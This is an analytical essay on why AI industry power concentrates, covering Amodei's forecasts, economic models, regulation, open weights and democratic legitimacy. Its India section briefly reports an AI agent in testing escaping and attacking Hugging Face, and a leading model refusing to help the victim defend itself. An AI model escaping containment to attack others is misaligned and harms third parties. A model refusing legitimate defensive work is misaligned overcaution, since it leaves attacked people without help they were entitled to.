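Simple arithmetic shows how a fixed cost limits the number of companies. The figures are invented, and the calculation is not Amodei's. Suppose AI companies equally share a yearly profit pool of $100 billion, before training costs, and each must spend $20 billion a year on training to stay at the frontier. With *n* companies, each receives $100 billion ÷ *n*, which covers its training costs only if *n* is five or less.

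If the pool then doubles to $200 billion while the cost of training triples to $60 billion, three companies would receive about $67 billion each and survive, but four would receive $50 billion each and lose money. The larger pool supports fewer companies. The limit is the pool divided by the training cost, rounded down, so it tends to fall when the cost grows faster than the pool.

The assumption of a fixed pool is generous, because competition usually reduces total profit. Amodei mentioned the standard economic model of this, Cournot competition, to Patel. Each company chooses how much to sell, given what the others are selling, and with only a few companies the price stays above cost. In the simplest textbook version, each of *n* identical companies earns 4/(*n* + 1)² of the profit a single company would earn alone. If the pool is that single company's profit, the limits become tighter.

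| Yearly profit pool | Training cost per company | Most that break even, fixed pool | Most that break even, Cournot competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $20 billion | 5 | 3 |
| $200 billion | $60 billion | 3 | 2 |
| $600 billion | $60 billion | 10 | 5 |

The three in the table does not support Amodei's forecast of "three, maybe four", because the table uses invented numbers and others would give different limits. An unequal split would also change the result. If buyers strongly prefer the best model, so that each company earns half as much as the one ranked above it, the top three in the $100 billion case earn $50 billion, $25 billion and $12.5 billion, and only the first two can pay for training.

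The last row complicates Amodei's forecast of three or four companies. He told Patel that training costs must eventually level off, because compute cannot keep tripling every year in an economy that grows far more slowly. If the pool kept growing after that, there would be room for more companies. His forecast would then have to depend on something else, perhaps the expertise he says a newcomer needs, or on the pool levelling off too.

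### Where the argument could fail

The scaling laws also give a reason to expect more competition. If each gain in quality requires multiplying compute, a company that spends half as much as the leader may have a model only slightly worse. Amodei used this reasoning when he told Patel why companies do not put everything into training. Raising the share of compute used for training from 50% to 70% gives a model only about 1.4 times as large, so each extra dollar is worth much less. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* applies the same reasoning to the whole industry and finds that extra spending on training was buying less and less advantage over open competitors.

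Scaling laws keep the number of AI companies small only if customers will pay a lot for a small improvement. They probably will for some work. A programmer who leaves a model to work alone for a day may find that a slightly better model finishes a job that the other would leave half done. Somebody who wants an email summarised would hardly notice the difference. Amodei's argument is therefore stronger for difficult work than for routine work, and how well it holds overall depends largely on which kind brings in more revenue.

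Patel raised a different objection, that discoveries about how to train models spread between companies very quickly. This suggested to him that the industry was "structurally diffusive", almost the reverse of what Amodei would write in August. Amodei talked mostly about how fast AI would speed up different kinds of work and did not really answer the objection. The August post suggests an answer, which is that a company can copy a rival's best method but still needs the chips to use it.

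Amodei also suggested how his argument might eventually fail. If AI systems learn to build AI systems, that skill could spread throughout the economy, and no company would keep much of an advantage in anything. He thought this might even be a good outcome if people had solved the safety problems first, but he placed it far in the future. AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so it may be closer than he suggested. Even then, whoever owned the most chips could run the most automated researchers.

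Competition can also grow for a time despite high entry costs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes rising training costs as a barrier to entry, yet finds that the market for running language models became less concentrated between early 2023 and early 2026. This is consistent with Amodei's forecast if the market began close to a monopoly and is moving toward three or four large companies, but it would contradict the forecast if the number of large companies kept rising.

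### Arthur's model of how chance decides who wins

The economist W. Brian Arthur formalised the other half of the explanation, the role of chance, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He considered two technologies that each become more attractive as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Two kinds of customers arrive in random order, and each kind begins with a different favourite. If many of one kind happen to arrive early, their favourite improves so much that even the others choose it, and the market is locked in from then on. Economists call such a process path dependent, because small early events decide a lasting outcome.

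A simpler model from the same family, which Arthur studied with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, needs only one rule. Two companies start with one customer each. Every new customer then picks a company at random, with a probability proportional to the square of the number of customers it already has. If the companies have *a* and *b* customers, the chance that the next one joins the first company is

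*a*² / (*a*² + *b*²).

At the start this is 1/2, so the first pick is a coin toss. The winner then has two customers against one, and its chance of getting the next is 4/5, or 80%. If it wins again, it leads by three to one and its chance rises to 9/10. After another win it is 16/17, about 94%. The company that wins the first pick goes on to win every later customer in about 54% of cases, and it ends up with practically the whole market in about 88% of cases. The two companies were identical, so an observer who knew everything about them could have predicted that one of them would win, but not which one.

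The number of companies that survive depends on the square in the rule. If customers chose in simple proportion to size, without squaring, neither company would take over. The market would settle at some lasting split, with every split from 0% to 100% equally likely. If size mattered even less, the companies would end up about equal. So in this model, the strength of the advantage from size determines whether the market concentrates, and the early draws determine which company benefits. The same combination of structure and chance would reconcile Amodei's statements, although he has not cited Arthur and the model is not his.

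The model applies to AI only if having customers now makes it easier to win customers later. Money is one such link. Amodei told Patel that a company without revenue could not raise funds or buy the next year's compute, so customers help to pay for the better model that attracts more customers. Data may be another link. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a business that builds an application on one company's AI and gradually learns to adapt that AI more cheaply, which gives it a reason to stay. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) derives a threshold beyond which this kind of feedback pushes the industry towards a natural monopoly, even if no company behaves unfairly. Both results are theoretical and depend on how strong the feedback is. Xu and colleagues find that the original supplier's hold weakens when the application builder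 can take its experience to another model.

With the squared rule the market ends in near-monopoly, whereas Amodei expects several companies. Differences in what the models do well could explain the gap. If some customers need the model that is best at programming and others need the one that is best at writing, a company that is behind overall can keep the customers its model suits. The cost of training then limits how many such companies there can be.

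The model also leaves out a lot, since it assumes that the two companies are equally good, their managers make no decisions, no third company can enter, and customers choose once and never leave. Only luck determines which company wins, whereas Amodei's own account of Anthropic's history includes many deliberate decisions.

Arthur's idea of chance can include some of those decisions. He counted an event as chance if it was too small or too particular for an outside analyst to know about beforehand, even if someone chose it. Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude in 2022 would qualify, since no economist studying the industry that year could have included it in a forecast.

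The assumption that customers never leave is the hardest to defend for AI. Companies release new models every few months, and many customers can easily switch to a better one. An early lead would then last only while the money, data and compute it brought in were enough to produce the next leading model.

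## The position that regulation concentrates power and open models spread it

Amodei's best-known critics in Silicon Valley also worry about concentrated power, but they think his remedy would make it worse. They argue that if the government decides who may release a powerful model, the companies that already have one will help write the rules, and few others will win approval. They want companies to release open-weight models instead. The investor Gavin Baker, the investor and former White House AI adviser David Sacks, and Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun argued along these lines in August 2026.

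A year earlier, Sacks thought power was spreading without any help. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he wrote that five American companies were "vigorously competing on frontier models" and that fears of a single dominant model looked mistaken, though this could change. He disagrees with Amodei partly because he sees a handful of rivals as healthy competition, while Amodei sees them as too few.

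### The August 2026 exchange

The August argument began on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, when Baker said that several people he trusted had told him Amodei had said that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some ...". Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World* quotes Baker. According to Kahn, Baker took the remark as evidence that Amodei wanted only Anthropic and the American government to decide who could use very powerful AI, and Sacks called it "hubristic".

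On 14 August Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called the claim "completely false". According to TechFeed's summary of a report by The Decoder, he added that economic concentration was what Anthropic feared most. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Baker thanked Douglas for "setting the record straight", but said that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard similar stories and believed them because they fitted Amodei's public messaging. Some later summaries say Douglas agreed with Baker, perhaps because Baker thanked him, but Douglas was contradicting him.

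Amodei replied to Baker on 15 August in two long posts about regulation and public trust. Sacks pointed out that he did not mention the alleged remark. That omission is only weak evidence that he made it, because two of his employees had already denied it and Baker had accepted the correction.

By then Baker was arguing more broadly that if AI is dangerous, people can either leave it to a few companies and politicians or spread it as widely as possible, and that history gives little reason to trust absolute power. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". Amodei called this "a false choice", arguing that rules can restrain the largest companies and leave smaller ones alone.

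### From compliance costs to a few approved companies

The critics first point to the cost of complying with regulation. A company that needs a certificate for its model has to pay lawyers, security staff and testers, and it helps to know people in government. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have all this, while start-ups would face "a much steeper climb", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year whatever the company's size. That would be 0.03% of revenue for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, and 4% for a company with revenue of $500 million.

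This matters less among companies that train frontier models, because they already spend billions on training. Another $20 million would rarely decide which of them survived. Compliance costs better explain why a small company might never grow into a rival.

The critics argue that the largest companies will shape the rules. Sacks cited the economist George Stigler, who held that industries often acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. A few companies with a great deal at stake will lobby hard, while the public does not organise because each person has little at stake. Sacks noted that Anthropic had hired several officials who worked on AI in the Biden administration. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, draws a comparison with makers of brand-name drugs designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market.

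Amodei relied on a comparison of fair institutions with courts, which do not depend on defendants for their budgets. He also supports an idea from Google's Hassabis for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA does depend on its members' dues, and the industry holds ten of the 22 seats on its board, as Signal/Noise's *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands* points out. Such a body would be easier for the industry to capture than a court.

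Capture also depends on who does the testing. Anthropic (2026) proposes independent evaluators with no financial interest in the company they examine, and suggests that an agency could assign highly rated ones at random. Random assignment would stop a company from choosing a lenient examiner. The July text of the US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the government license private verifiers to assess "very large" frontier developers. Congress could require approval but leave out such protections, which would make the critics' objection much stronger.

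The last part of the argument is that requiring government permission to release models could hurt start-ups more than large companies. In his June essay, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that fails safety tests, as the Federal Aviation Administration can keep an unsafe aircraft out of service. Sacks called this "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues that Chinese companies would not have to join. Delay could do more harm than the cost of compliance, since models become outdated within months. A large company can sell its previous model while it waits, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell.

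Kahn took Amodei's side, pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, even though chains find the rules easier to follow. Restaurants are cheap to open, so they are a poor guide to AI. His other example, the car industry, is a better comparison. It is fairly concentrated, but he does not think regulation is the main reason.

AI companies also became very large while the federal government hardly regulated them, so regulation cannot explain most of the economic concentration that Amodei described to Kamath. The critics are predicting that regulation would add to that concentration.

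### Whom SB 53 exempts

When Kamath suggested that regulation would keep newcomers out, Amodei cited SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported. He said it "exempted everyone who makes under $500 million a year in revenue" and applied only to Anthropic and "three or four other companies", according to The Singju Post's transcript. In August he went further and wrote that companies below the threshold were completely exempt.

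Amodei's description is legally wrong, though close to right in practice. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting the revenue of companies under the same control. Smaller frontier developers are exempt from the heaviest duties, but they must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They also may not make false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. However, very few companies with revenue below the threshold can afford to train a model that large.

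SB 53 is also a poor example of a law that creates a few approved companies, because it doesn't require anyone to get approval. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and California can fine the large ones up to $1 million for a violation.

Anthropic's own proposal of June 2026 is much stricter, and the critics' argument applies to it with more force.

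| | SB 53, smaller frontier developer | SB 53, large frontier developer | Anthropic's June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations | over 10^25 operations |
| Money | revenue up to $500 million | revenue over $500 million | AI revenue over $500 million, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Main publications | basic facts about each model | safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | safety framework, test results and a risk report every six months |
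| Outside evaluation | not required | not required, but developers must disclose any | required |
| Power to stop a release | none | none | several options, including through the courts |

The spending test would cover a well-funded challenger before it had any revenue. Amodei told Patel that a newcomer to the frontier might need $100 billion, so by his own estimate no serious challenger could stay exempt for long. When WIRED put a similar point to Anthropic, Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, said it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in revenue. WIRED replied that a handful of start-ups might soon do so, because a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. The exemption therefore helps small companies mainly while they are not competing with Anthropic at the frontier.

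Exemptions can also shrink. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that the bill's compute threshold might miss some powerful models, and the company's 2026 proposal sets one ten times lower. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day need legislation too.

A rule can hurt companies that are exempt from it. Most small AI businesses build on a large model that somebody else trained. If a regulator stops a large developer from publishing a model's weights, the businesses that would have used them are worse off.

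This could happen even if the regulator treats every developer alike. Amodei wants sufficiently capable models to pass the same safety tests whether they are open or closed. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model, but nobody can recall published weights. If tests confirm that this makes open models riskier, a regulator will block more of them than closed models of similar ability. That might be right for public safety, but it would leave more technical power with companies that sell closed models. Amodei says good rules can "leave room for open-weights models", though the number that could be released would depend on the test results.

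Other rules that Amodei favours could help challengers. He supports stricter tests for the best models than for those behind them. He also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July asking the American government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Amodei would slow the best models and let others catch up, which would narrow the leaders' technical advantage. But the limit would bind challengers too once they reached it, and the established companies would still have more customers and chips.

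### The open letter on open weights

In July a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, performed nearly as well as the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the letter in his first post on X, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

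More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Baker's own firm, Atreides Management. Anthropic was the only frontier company to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

The signatories mostly write about economic power. A business that can download a model does not depend on one supplier, and it can use a cheap model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for difficult tasks. They expect this to increase competition among model developers, chipmakers, cloud companies and application builders. They also argue that a few closed models create "single points of failure", whereas outsiders can examine an open model and find its weaknesses. They admit that a developer loses control of a model's weights after publishing them.

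LeCun's case is more about political and cultural influence. He compares AI to the printing press and the internet, which gave people better access to knowledge, and argues that a society needs AI systems with different values for the same reason it needs varied media. He had made the accusation of capture before, in a post quoted by Futurism that named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

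Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, fears a drift towards concentration "not by design", but because of the incentives of a few organisations. That is close to Amodei's "almost by accident", yet Konwinski concludes that research should be open. He thinks many leaders of frontier companies are thoughtful, but he objects that a company which controls access to the best models may start to see itself as their governor. He wrote of a decision that Anthropic had reversed that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make".

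The list of signatories is weaker evidence than Baker suggested when he treated it as proof that the debate was over. Nvidia and cloud companies gain when more people run their own models, because those people need chips or rented computers. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed OpenAI on the other side. The letter is also narrower than Baker's position. Its signatories oppose a ban and "premature restrictions", but they could still support safety tests, and Hassabis and Altman had both called for regulation before their companies signed.

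Amodei opposes a ban too. In the reply Anthropic published on 27 July, he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and agreed that they widen access and increase competition, at least for some uses. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a capable model could help somebody make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds his concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

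The critics' argument is stronger against the measures Amodei supports than against the ban he rejects. He wants to keep powerful chips out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He says distillation brings Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. Chinese companies also publish the strongest open-weight models. If his measures worked, those models would fall further behind, and Anthropic would face less competition from cheap substitutes. His stated reason, the danger of authoritarian governments gaining the most powerful AI, may be a good one, but the measures would still increase the economic concentration that made him uncomfortable.

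### How much compute an open model needs

Amodei replied that open weights do little more than shift power towards whoever has the most compute. How far he was right depends on what people want to do with the model.

To run a copy, an organisation needs enough chips to hold the model's parameters in memory. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. Eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold that, with some room left for users' conversations. Newer models may need several times as many chips.

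Signal/Noise reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for a data centre with 220,000 chips, or about $68,000 a chip each year. Eight chips would therefore cost about $545,000 a year. The Indian government offers chips on a public portal for about 65 rupees an hour, so eight would cost about 4.6 million rupees a year, or roughly $50,000. The comparison is rough because the chips are not identical, but a university, a hospital group or a medium-sized company could afford either price. Amodei's reply understates what open weights offer an organisation that wants a good model under its own control. It also understates how much they help with LeCun's hope of systems with different values, since adapting an existing model takes far less compute than training one.

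Amodei's reply is much stronger for work that needs thousands of copies at once. The data centre that Anthropic rents has enough chips for 27,500 sets of eight, while the Indian portal's 38,000 chips would make 4,750. A company that can run many more copies for research or programming has an advantage even if everybody has the same weights. Somebody with a great deal of compute also has to train the next model and then choose to publish its weights. The letter's signatories seem to recognise this, because they ask policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers.

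Anthropic itself depends on other companies' chips. It leases some from SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. If controlling chips gives a company power, Anthropic's suppliers hold some of it. Amodei partly acknowledged this when he said that hardware providers might share in that power.

### The argument from India

Pravin Kaushal, an Indian entrepreneur and columnist, accepts Amodei's diagnosis but questions his remedies. Writing in The Wire, an Indian news site, he agrees that SB 53 spares small companies but says that access and price, not compliance, have held back start-ups in Bengaluru and Pune. He adds that rules made for frontier companies could still affect India if they become purchasing standards, because certification schemes designed in Washington and Sacramento could then determine what a hospital in Kochi is permitted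 to buy.

Kaushal also objects to how Anthropic released its most capable model in June. Automatic filters send requests about offensive cybersecurity and much of biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, and only a few vetted partners get an unrestricted version. Anthropic advised against using the filtered model for professional drug development. Kaushal contrasts this with Amodei's hope that AI will cure most diseases, and observes that researchers now have to apply for access to the best model for that work.

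He gives a more concrete example from cybersecurity. In July an AI agent that a rival company was testing escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Signal/Noise, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a leading American model, which refused because it could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then used an open model, GLM-5.2. The incident shows that a filter meant to stop attackers can also block their victims, though one case is not enough to establish that open models help defenders more in general.

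Without accusing Anthropic of bad faith, Kaushal argues that people should judge a rule by who ends up bearing its burden, and that "the firm that sets the standard becomes the standard's principal beneficiary". However, much of what he criticises is Anthropic's own policy, including its decision, which no regulator imposed, to keep customers' data for 30 days even where they had negotiated otherwise. His evidence therefore supports Konwinski's worry about companies acting as governors more than Sacks's worry about regulation. Some of his remedies are themselves rules. He wants the Indian government to buy only from companies that publish how often their filters block legitimate requests, and to forbid suppliers from changing data terms after signing a contract.

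Governments can cut off access as well. According to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, in June the American Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic responded by switching off one of them, Fable 5, for every user worldwide. An Indian company that relied on Fable 5 had no say in the decision. If it had been running an open-weight model on Indian chips, it could have kept working, though the model would probably have been weaker.

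## The position that the concentration was chosen

Sacks and his allies fear that regulation will concentrate power, and Amodei thinks the cost of the technology already does. Other critics think people chose this concentration when founders built AI in private companies, investors paid for it and governments let them. None of these critics was answering Amodei's remark to Kamath. One wrote a month before it, and the others were writing about regulation, public ownership or democracy. But if they are right, Amodei was wrong to say that power is concentrating "almost by accident."

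### Decisions by founders, investors and governments

Amodei's account of leaving OpenAI supports this view. In The Singju Post's transcript, he tells Kamath that people with a strong vision shouldn't argue with someone else's vision but should "just go off and do your own thing". He adds, "Then you're responsible for your own mistakes." He and his co-founders could have worked in a university or set up a non-profit, as OpenAI's founders first did. Instead, they set up a for-profit company that had a public purpose in its charter and needed investors.

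In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the computer-security expert Schneier and his co-author Sanders write that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what Google and Meta would do with AI. Each group asked the public to trust its own laboratory instead. In their view, market incentives then "co-opted" both laboratories. If that history is right, the founders saw early on that a few companies might control AI, and they responded by starting their own.

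Investors made it possible to do this in private. According to an article in Fortune (2026), a successful start-up can now raise billions from private investors, let employees sell some of their shares and "retain control", so it has little reason to list on a stock exchange. The article blames American securities law more, for making listing expensive and risky. Anthropic also tightly controlled who could own it. In May 2026 it cracked down on trading in its shares among private investors, and some of them began to wonder what they actually owned, according to RealClearMarkets' *With Anthropic, Do Investors Own What They Think They Own?* (2026).

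Governments mostly chose by not intervening, but in September President Trump chose explicitly. Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that companies slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could catch up. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that Altman agreed within hours and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The proposal concerned speed more than concentration, but like the July letter on pacing, it could have narrowed the leaders' advantage.

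### Kamath's comparison with rich critics of capitalism

Kamath discussed Amodei's sincerity before turning to whether the concentration was chosen. He had been in the room at Davos, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders, when Amodei and Hassabis talked about stopping AI from changing things too quickly. He told Amodei that such talk creates distrust on social media, where nobody believes people who claim to be doing good. He suggested that Amodei be "more capitalistic" and admit that Anthropic has shareholders and seeks a profit.

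Amodei disagreed and asked people to judge Anthropic by its actions. He cited its decision to hold back an early version of Claude in 2022, positions on chip policy that had angered its suppliers, and public disagreements with the American administration.

Kamath then asked whether this was "a bit like rich people saying capitalism is bad". He said that rich people who really thought so, or who were that troubled by inequality, could simply "stop accumulating further wealth" and encourage their friends to stop too.

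Amodei replied that he doesn't think AI is bad. He expects the market to deliver a lot of good through AI but thinks somebody has to steer. He compared this to driving towards a good place along a road with trees and potholes, where the driver might have to slow down for a while. He said he was more like a rich person who calls capitalism a force for good but wants society to deal with pollution and inequality.

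This answers only part of the charge. A person can consistently build a technology he thinks is good and warn about its dangers. But the concentration of power had made Amodei uncomfortable earlier in the conversation, and his own comparison weakens his defense on that subject. A rich person who worries about inequality is just the sort of person Kamath had described, and Kamath had asked why such a person keeps accumulating.

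Amodei could have given a better answer. A rich person who stops earning is still rich, whereas a frontier company that stops training new models soon loses its customers, and its influence over the industry with them. A rich person can also campaign for a higher tax on the rich without paying extra in the meantime, because his payment alone would hardly change inequality, but he has to accept the tax once it becomes law.

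His request to be judged by actions is fair, though he picked the examples himself. They suggest that Anthropic will accept commercial losses for safety, which is different from giving up power. Its later actions are mixed. In September it committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and its founders have pledged most of their wealth. But it also kept growing as fast as it could raise money.

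The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*, from June 2026, gives a reason to be careful with such evidence. The writer, a climate reporter, compares Amodei's proposals for regulation with the climate pledges of oil companies. Before the Paris climate talks in 2015, Saudi Aramco, Shell and other producers announced their support for an effective global agreement. Many backed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce. In 2021 a few European producers drew up fairly plausible plans to cut oil and gas production, apparently because they feared governments would force them to. Governments never did, and the companies abandoned most of the plans. Throughout, oil companies lobbied against rules they disliked.

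The reporter grants that Amodei may believe his own warnings, but concludes that he and Altman are executives "with a financial interest in a regulatory regime that preserves their business model". By presenting their products as almost mystical, they also make themselves look like the only people qualified to write the rules. The comparison with oil companies would be more damaging if Amodei had lobbied against binding rules as they did, but the article gives no example of that. His June proposals would have let the government block his own company's models.

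The reporter also notes that the world runs on fossil fuels but not on language models, and that almost everyone can remember life before language models. A society that doesn't yet depend on a product is better able to decide how much power its makers should have. Amodei expects the economy to depend heavily on AI companies soon, so by his forecast that ability is weakening.

A second New Republic article, *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, observes that companies like Anthropic warn about AI and then take in tens of billions of dollars. This counts against Amodei's claim that warnings are bad marketing, but it doesn't refute it, since customers may have bought the models despite the warnings.

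### Public ownership and wider share ownership

Schneier and Sanders want the United States to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if stock market investors reject them. In August they thought such a rejection quite possible, because models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, while competitors were giving similar ones away. They would split each company in two. Researchers would work in something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, which already manages a $200 billion research portfolio. The data centres would become locally or regionally owned utilities, like public water or electricity suppliers, with strictly regulated prices.

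Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. None competes with Anthropic at the frontier, but they show that a government can choose to develop AI itself. Schneier and Sanders put little of the blame on individuals. "The problem isn't the people or the products, it's the system," they write. On their account, founders with decent motives ended up protecting investors because they had built companies that depended on investors. This is fairly close to Amodei's structural explanation, except that they think a country could change the structure by changing the owner.

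Their condition now looks unlikely to be met, since investors paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares in November. Nationalisation would also keep technical power concentrated and add it to the political power a government already has. Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that they did not trust the current administration, or any administration, with that power.

Vlad Tenev, chief executive of the share-trading app Robinhood, would keep the companies private but have more people own them. *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that he replied to Amodei's January essay by saying that AI was worsening the "extreme economic concentration of power in the hands of AI's Silicon Valley backers". Hoffman summarizes the reply as saying that Amodei was worried about the wrong apocalypse. That is a little unfair, because the essay also warned about enormous fortunes.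 But Amodei proposed taxes and philanthropy, which redistribute money after the owners have made it, whereas Tenev wants more people to share in the gains from the start.

Hoffman supports Tenev's diagnosis with the example of Google, which was worth $23 billion when it went public in 2004 and about $4 trillion in January 2026. Public shareholders therefore had the chance to multiply their money by about 174. Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion. To give its new shareholders the same multiple it would have to be worth

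$1.5 trillion × 174 ≈ $260 trillion,

which is roughly twice what the whole world produces in a year. If it reached the $30 trillion that Amodei imagines for a leading AI company, they would make 20 times their money. That would be an excellent return, but investors who bought at the valuation Kamath quoted in February would have made almost 80 times theirs.

Tenev had already proposed his remedy in December 2025, when replying to Senator Bernie Sanders about AI data centres. He traced public fears to a sense of economic exclusion and wanted to give "retail investors exposure to private AI companies", according to Benzinga's *Robinhood's Vlad Tenev Addresses Bernie Sanders' AI Concerns* (2025). American rules keep most retail investors, ordinary people investing their own money, out of private companies by reserving many share sales for "accredited" investors, who qualify mainly by income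 or wealth.

Robinhood (2026) argues that regulators never based these thresholds on evidence of who invests well. It cites research in which financial literacy was a better predictor of share ownership than wealth was. However, that research is about who takes part in the stock market, so it is weak evidence of who can judge a private company with few published accounts. According to the venture capital firm a16z, Tenev also wants to turn private shares into digital tokens that retail investors could buy before a company lists.

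Hoffman points out that all this would be great for Robinhood. Tenev's remedy might also need the companies' cooperation, and Anthropic's crackdown on share trading in May suggests that he couldn't count on it. Even if the companies cooperated, small shareholders would gain some of the profits from AI but hardly any control, so the same few people would still decide how to develop it. If a million people had each bought $1,000 of Anthropic's shares when it listed, they would together have owned less than a tenth of 1% of the company.

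### Amodei's "legitimate democratic processes" and Lovely's reply

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills reported on 25 November 2026 that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that executives at other companies were objecting. Mills also mentioned an old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit and described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

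Amodei denied the same day that he held any such view. *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* (Nash, 2026) quotes his post at length. He wrote that a constant theme of his essays was "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". He argued that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, but that even if they were right, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He said this argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. He was less opposed to AI doing particular jobs by itself, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

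Amodei's phrase about democratic processes concerned whether machines should govern people, but the journalist Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, applied it to the companies. Lovely argues that a democratic process for a technology as important as Amodei believes AI to be would begin by deciding whether to build it at all. "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance," Lovely writes. Lovely thinks hardly anybody has done more than Amodei to decide that question for everyone else. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* similarly criticizes companies that praise democracy but deploy dangerous technology without asking people.

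Lovely thinks the companies offer little in place of a vote. Anthropic and a non-profit once brought together about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Lovely calls such exercises little more than "market research", because the company decides what to do with the answers and doesn't ask whether the model should exist.

The timing also troubles Lovely. Amodei told Patel in February that representative governments might have some input into the constitution, but that he wouldn't do this today because legislation is so slow. In September CBS asked him whether he would give up the technology to the government. He answered "to the right combination of governments", then said he didn't know about handing it over and preferred joint oversight, which "would be the work of years". Yet he has written that AI able to do the work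 of "a country of geniuses" could be about a year away. If he is right about both timelines, democratic oversight will come after the most important decisions have been made.

Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. The comparison is striking, but it leaves out why Amodei hesitates. He worries that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could, which is at least partly a democratic concern.

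The claim that people would vote against AI is also a guess. Castro cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community, but people often oppose local building projects whose products they use. Elected governments rarely put a new technology to a vote before anyone builds it, and they could have restricted AI. Lovely's best reply is that Amodei expects AI to replace most human labour, so he can't easily claim that the ordinary procedure for new products is enough.

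Amodei's argument against autocracy is even harder for him to answer. He founded Anthropic because he doubted that OpenAI would develop AI in the right way and thought he could do better. Perhaps he could, but he says that better decisions do not make a ruler legitimate, and the same seems to be true of a company whose decisions affect everybody.

### Results that people foresee but do not intend

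Amodei could reply to all these critics that no one chose the overall result, even though each company chose its own course. He hasn't put it in those words, but in January he described something like it as a "trap". In a passage that SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes, he wrote that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain.

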